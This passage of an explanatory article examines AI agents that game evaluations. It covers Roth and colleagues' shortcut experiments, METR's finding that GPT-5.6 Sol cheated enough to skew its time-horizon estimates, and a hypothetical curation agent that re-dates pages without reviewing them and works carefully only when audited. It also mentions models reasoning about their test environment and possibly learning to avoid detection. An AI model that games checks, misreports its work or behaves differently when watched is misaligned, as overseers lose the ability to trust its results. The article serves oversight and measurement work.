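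Roth and colleagues give two reasons to think that many of these shortcuts were deliberate. Some models acknowledged the rules in their reasoning and then broke them. In runs of ten word games with memory between games, the three models tested almost always used the shortcut again after using it once. But the researchers concede that an agent might open a file out of curiosity, or trigger a planted bug without understanding it. In the main test, the instructions didn't forbid agents from looking at other files. The software can establish that an agent opened a particular file but, like a log entry, it leaves the motive uncertain.

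The rates from the three experiments shouldn't be ranked against each other, because the tasks, the models and the meaning of "shortcut" all differ.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

A measurement can depend more on how evaluators classify shortcuts than on anything else. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to measure the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same set-up.

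| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, though both are based on the same model and the same attempts. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the lowest roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, while the highest would put GPT-5.6 Sol far ahead of both. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. According to The Decoder, only five of the test's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, so estimates above 16 hours depend on very little data.

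Leaving out the disputed attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so it was not a neutral choice. A company has the same three options when calculating its share of reviewed pages. Suppose 1,600 of its 2,000 pages have a recent date, but the agent dated 400 of those without reading them. The share is 80% if those 400 count as reviewed and 60% if they don't. If the company excludes them entirely, the share is 1,200 out of 1,600, or 75%, even though none of the 400 pages is any more reliable. A company should choose its rule before it sees the results.

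METR also observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the environment in which it was being tested, and thinks the wording of a task can affect how often models cheat. METR took some comfort from how open the misbehaviour was, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehaviour. If a later model misbehaved far less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. A company should be just as wary of a curation agent that suddenly passes every test for gaming.

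### Does motive matter once the effect is known?

One side of this dispute holds that an edit can be judged by its effect alone, because the effect is what readers experience. The company can also reduce the damage without determining why the agent made the edit. When Thaman restricted access to files, added checks on intermediate steps and protected the scoring programs, the shortcut rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models still completed about as many tasks (82.8%, compared with 83.2%).

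Even blame may not require a motive. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define how blameworthy an action *a* is for a bad outcome, compared with an alternative *a*′, as

δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

Here δ is how much more likely the bad outcome is under *a* than under *a*′ (or zero if it is less likely), and c is the cost of an action. N is larger than any of the costs, and a smaller N makes cost count for more. Suppose a freshly dated page is wrong 18% of the time if the agent skips the review and 2% if it reviews the page properly, so δ is 0.16. If a proper review costs 20 units more and N is 100, the result is 0.16 × (100 − 20)/100 = 0.128.

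The formula doesn't include intention, and its probabilities don't have to be the agent's own. If a doctor never read a drug's warnings, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use the probabilities the doctor should have known. An agent that conscientiously checked prices against last year's list would be in a similar position.

They treat praise differently, giving none for a good outcome that the agent didn't intend. By that standard, an agent that merges duplicates well only because the company counts them deserves no praise for the better page, even though readers benefit from it.

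Others argue that motive matters because it predicts what the agent will do on pages nobody checks. An agent that is trying to raise its score may work carefully only where it expects an audit. Roth and colleagues' word games give this argument some support, since one shortcut was a strong sign that more would follow.

But a company can often make that prediction without knowing the motive. For example, the experts' random sample of 50 re-dated pages also gave an estimate for the other 250. Knowing the motive is more useful for pages the sample doesn't represent, such as next month's pages under a new metric or pages the agent knows are exempt from audits. But Roth and colleagues found that a model's tendency to take shortcuts in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another, so an agent that games review dates may still merge pages honestly.

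The company can test the prediction by giving the agent two similar batches of overdue pages and telling it that experts will audit only the first. If the experts secretly check both and find 2% of the re-dated pages wrong in the first batch and 18% in the second, the company knows that it can't trust the agent's unaudited dates, even if it doesn't know what the agent wanted.
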